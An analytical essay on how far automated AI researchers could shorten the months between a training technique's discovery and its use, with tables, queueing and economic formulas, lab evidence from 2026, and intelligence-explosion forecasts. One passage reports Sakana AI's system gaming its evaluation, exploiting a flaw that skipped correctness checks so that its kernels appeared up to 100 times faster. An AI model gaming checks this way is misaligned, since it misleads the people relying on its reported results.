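Automated AI researchers could take over most of the reading, judging and coding involved in adopting a technique, but they would still have to wait for test and training runs to finish. In the example below, human work takes up 5 months of a 12-month lag. If automated researchers did that work instantly, the lag would still be 7 months.

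### Human work, computation and calendar time

Diffusion is almost entirely human work. An automated researcher could read every new paper on the day it came out and try the promising ideas in a small model, instead of waiting for another lab to use them first. This could help most with minor improvements. Google's tests favoured RMSNorm in 2021, yet PaLM did not use it, probably because the saving was too small to be a priority. If engineering time cost almost nothing, a lab could adopt many such improvements.

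During verification, people choose the ablations, tune the settings and interpret the results, while chips run the training. Integration is mostly programming, although engineers also need machine time to try their code on hundreds or thousands of chips. Most of the waiting is for the lab to finish one training run and carry out the next. People also test the new model before release, and automated testers could shorten that step.

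Suppose a technique needs one month of diffusion, three of verification, four of integration and four of waiting. The table shows what happens if human work becomes faster and everything else stays the same.

| Step | Months today | Human work | If human work is 10 times faster | If it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Verification | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Integration | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 1 |
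| Waiting | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 7.5 | 7 |

If s is the speed of human work compared with today, the lag in months is:

lag = 7 + 5/s

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Doubling the speed of human work saves 2.5 months, half of the possible saving. Increasing the speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves less than another two weeks.

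### Shorter runs, better tests and longer queues

An average wait of four months is optimistic, because the waiting-time formula gives that figure only for a lab that starts a one-month run every two months. For a lab that starts a three-month run every six months, the formula gives eight months.

| Case | Human work as today | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 7.5 | 7 |
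| Eight months of waiting | 16 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Half as much time on test runs | 11 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Two months of waiting | 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Half the test runs and two months of waiting | 9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Exact speed-up, with no test runs or waiting | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |

Automated researchers could shorten the lag most for exact speed-ups, because nearly all of that lag is time spent reading and programming. They could shorten it much less for techniques that need a new pretraining run every time.

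Automated researchers could also reduce the time spent on test runs by choosing better experiments. Suppose a lab does four two-week runs in sequence. If its researchers could predict two of the results from earlier data, they would need one month instead of two. Good human researchers already skip tests this way, but an automated researcher that had studied every experiment in the lab's history might do it better.

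Faster human work could also make testing slower, if researchers come up with more candidates than the chips can handle. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random test lengths, the average time a candidate spends waiting and being tested is:

time = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of candidates the chips can test in a month and λ is the number that arrive. If the chips can test 10 a month, the average time is half a month when 8 arrive and two months when 9.5 arrive. The extra month and a half would raise the 7.5-month lag in the example to 9 months. To avoid this, the lab would have to reject more ideas before they reached the chips, so selecting ideas well could be more valuable than coding them quickly.

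### Lag and rate

A shorter lag does not by itself make progress faster. Suppose one useful technique enters the process every month and takes 12 months to get through it. Twelve techniques are in the process at any time, and one comes out each month. If the lag falls to 7 months, the lab gets five techniques early, but after that it still gets one each month. Its models are five months ahead of where they would have been, but they improve at the same rate as before.

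To raise the rate, the lab has to find more or better techniques. Automated researchers could do this even if the lag stayed at 12 months.

The lag does limit the rate when nobody can start on one technique until the previous one has worked at full scale. Three such techniques take 36 months with a 12-month lag and 21 months with a 7-month lag. Real techniques seldom depend on one another this strictly. Moonshot published KDA, which refines Gated DeltaNet, four months before Qwen used Gated DeltaNet in its flagship series. DeepSeek used a 27-billion-parameter model, a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek V4, to find the fault in Hyper-Connections. In both cases, a medium-sized test was enough for the next step.

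The feedback loop of AI systems improving AI systems is closer to a strict chain, because a better automated researcher is itself a trained model and can't help with the next generation until its own training is finished. Suppose each generation does the human part of the work twice as fast as the one before. If all 12 months were human work, successive generations would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many would fit into 24 months. If seven of the 12 months can't be shortened, they take 12, 9.5, 8.25 and about 7.6 months, and no generation takes less than seven.

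A lab can shorten this chain somewhat by using a model internally before releasing it and by improving it with further post-training between pretraining runs. Such post-training can be quick. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took just over eight days.

### AI-written kernels and ported programs

Integration takes the most human work in the example, and AI systems have already sped up some of it, particularly where a program can check the result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. The system made a matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini's training 23 percent faster on average, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The overall saving was smaller because the kernel must have accounted for only about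 a twentieth of the training time, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

The engineering time AlphaEvolve saved matters more for the adoption lag than the 1 percent it cut from Gemini's training time. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks or months of expert work to days of automated experiments. It also made a FlashAttention kernel 32 percent faster, and by 2026 coding agents were writing their own attention kernels.

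This works only if the evaluator is sound. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels up to 100 times as fast as the originals. It soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid some correctness checks.

Agents can also rewrite large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported the roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. The original code was almost six times as long as the core of Megatron-LM, so the size of a training system's code should no longer add months to integration.

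Porting is a favourable case, though, because engineers can compare the new program with the old one on any input. A lab that adds a new attention layer has no such reference for how well the model should learn. Hugging Face restarted a training run after a trillion tokens because of a subtle bug in its code for splitting a model across chips. Agents may write such code in a day but still need weeks of machine time to find out that it is wrong.

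Evidence from everyday work at OpenAI suggests that AI agents help, but unevenly. Epoch AI found that in the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort changes rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. According to OpenAI figures cited in the Chinese site Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), agents independently completed 23 percent of tasks that take two to four hours in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of agents in its own research, also describes their performance as uneven.

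AI systems are further from doing a researcher's whole job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

Another source of evidence is the public speed contest in which Muon first appeared. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* discusses a study of 77 records from the contest, including AI agents' role in them. It warns that agents may have taken ideas from published papers and code, and that the list of records leaves out failed attempts. The contest also uses a 124-million-parameter model on eight chips, so a frontier lab would still need to test a record-setting technique at larger scale.

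### Did progress speed up in 2026?

If automated researchers were already finding more techniques or getting them into models sooner, frontier models should be improving faster. OpenAI's record of its base models is the most striking evidence that they are. Pachocki reports each model's log-perplexity on text kept out of training:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A value of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and 0.76 means 47 percent. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

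Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is high partly because the earlier period was slow. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about as much as the first line falls in more than three years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning models.

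A backlog could explain the sudden change without any help from AI. gw attributes the change to two years of human research that OpenAI had been unable to use in a larger pretraining run, along with computing power that had also gone unused. If one technique becomes ready each month but none enters a base model for 24 months, the next run can include all 24. The loss then falls steeply even though nobody is developing techniques any faster.

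gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the earlier evidence about waiting time well. It also makes a different prediction from automated research, since a backlog eventually runs out. If the backlog explains most of the change, OpenAI's loss curve should flatten in 2027 unless the company also increases its training compute sharply.

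The measurements may exaggerate the change. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for this, the scores could understate the progress between those models.

Broader measures of ability have not broken their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a note in which METR hypothesizes that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer.

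Pretraining loss and ability can diverge. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and also cautioned that loss does not reflect this second phase of training.

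According to Huxiu, METR estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check which interpretation fits best.

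Anthropic's acceleration may have resulted from an adoption lag. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI.

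Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, but releasing a first version is a different step from scaling up the method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also links an earlier acceleration, found in three of the four measures it examined, to the arrival of reasoning models. This explanation doesn't require researchers to have worked faster, though they may have.

Google's statements are harder to interpret. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more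 compute and organizational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 29 November that AI's help with its own development was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release schedule. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists four Gemini 4 releases in just over five weeks.

The two accounts can both be true if AI contributed a great deal to these models while other parts of the process kept the overall pace about the same. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between Argon in October and the later models. The October finding is the better evidence for now, because Google based it on a dedicated assessment, while Kavukcuoglu made his remarks in a newspaper interview. We also can't infer much about pretraining from the four releases, since a lab can make several models from one base or train them at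 the same time.

### Experiments as a limit

The longer-term debate is whether AI systems could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which they improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to this idea. If progress requires compute-heavy experiments, adding researchers eventually stops helping.

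Both sides have discussed this objection using a standard formula from economics. With equal weights for compute K and research labour L, it gives the rate of progress as:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K and L both start at 1. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. If labour becomes unlimited while compute stays at 1, R rises only to ½^(1/ρ), which is 2 for ρ = −1, about 5.7 for ρ = −0.4, and 32 for ρ = −0.2. So even a modest dependence on compute limits R, and the limit varies greatly with ρ.

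Critics of this calculation question the equal weights. For a lab with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee, the same formula with ρ = −0.2 implies that adding any number of brilliant colleagues could make the lab at most 32 times as fast. Real labs, with their large staffs, are presumably much more than 32 times as fast as that lab, so the formula must be wrong for at least one of the two starting points.

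Compute has grown much faster than research staff, so labor may be scarcer today than equal weights imply. If so, automated researchers would help more than the formula predicts. But labs spend most of their research and development compute on work other than final training runs, which suggests they find experiments very valuable.

Automated researchers could also help a lab learn more with the same chips. A more efficient algorithm lets the lab run more experiments, and better judgement lets it learn more from each one. But some techniques give much larger gains in large models, so tests on small models can miss them.

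Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines what this means for forecasts. Many of these depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement helps researchers find the next one fast enough for progress to accelerate; otherwise, if r is below 1, progress slows down. Estimates of r based on recent history could be too high, because labs discovered techniques and then trained ever larger models, which made those techniques more valuable, but compute would stay nearly constant during a software intelligence explosion.

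Davidson agrees with this objection but thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. In an invented example with a longer gap between measurements, a lab trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. If the lab instead used the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, matching it with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new ones would be 2.5 times as efficient.

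Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these gains, so if the two models are a year apart, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. That could still change the conclusion, since an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold of 1. If labs measure every few months, compute grows less between measurements and the correction is smaller. Davidson's conclusion is therefore safest if labs measure that often or if r is well above 1.

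### Retraining as a limit

A lab can find a better algorithm in a day and still need months to train a model that uses it. People who expect training to remain a firm limit argue that this makes the feedback loop slow however good the researchers are. The example with the seven-month minimum is a simple version of their argument.

Forethought replies, based on its retraining calculations, that labs can keep the delay small by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten their training runs, provided they start early. This argument is strongest for pretraining. Shorter runs do less to speed up safety testing that involves people, and a lab in a race may prefer to use the whole gain to train a stronger model.

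In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They define a year of progress by the recent pace, which includes gains from both better software and more compute.

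Cutting the lag from 12 to 7 months would not come close to producing this. Even if each technique had to wait for the one before it, progress would be only 1.7 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would have to come from finding more or better techniques and testing many of them at once. How well researchers can divide up that work is another open question. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, considers parallelization a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion.

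Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute. In the example, measuring this would take one extra training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute the 2026 model needed. Labs may be able to estimate much of the result from the smaller runs they already do before choosing a design.
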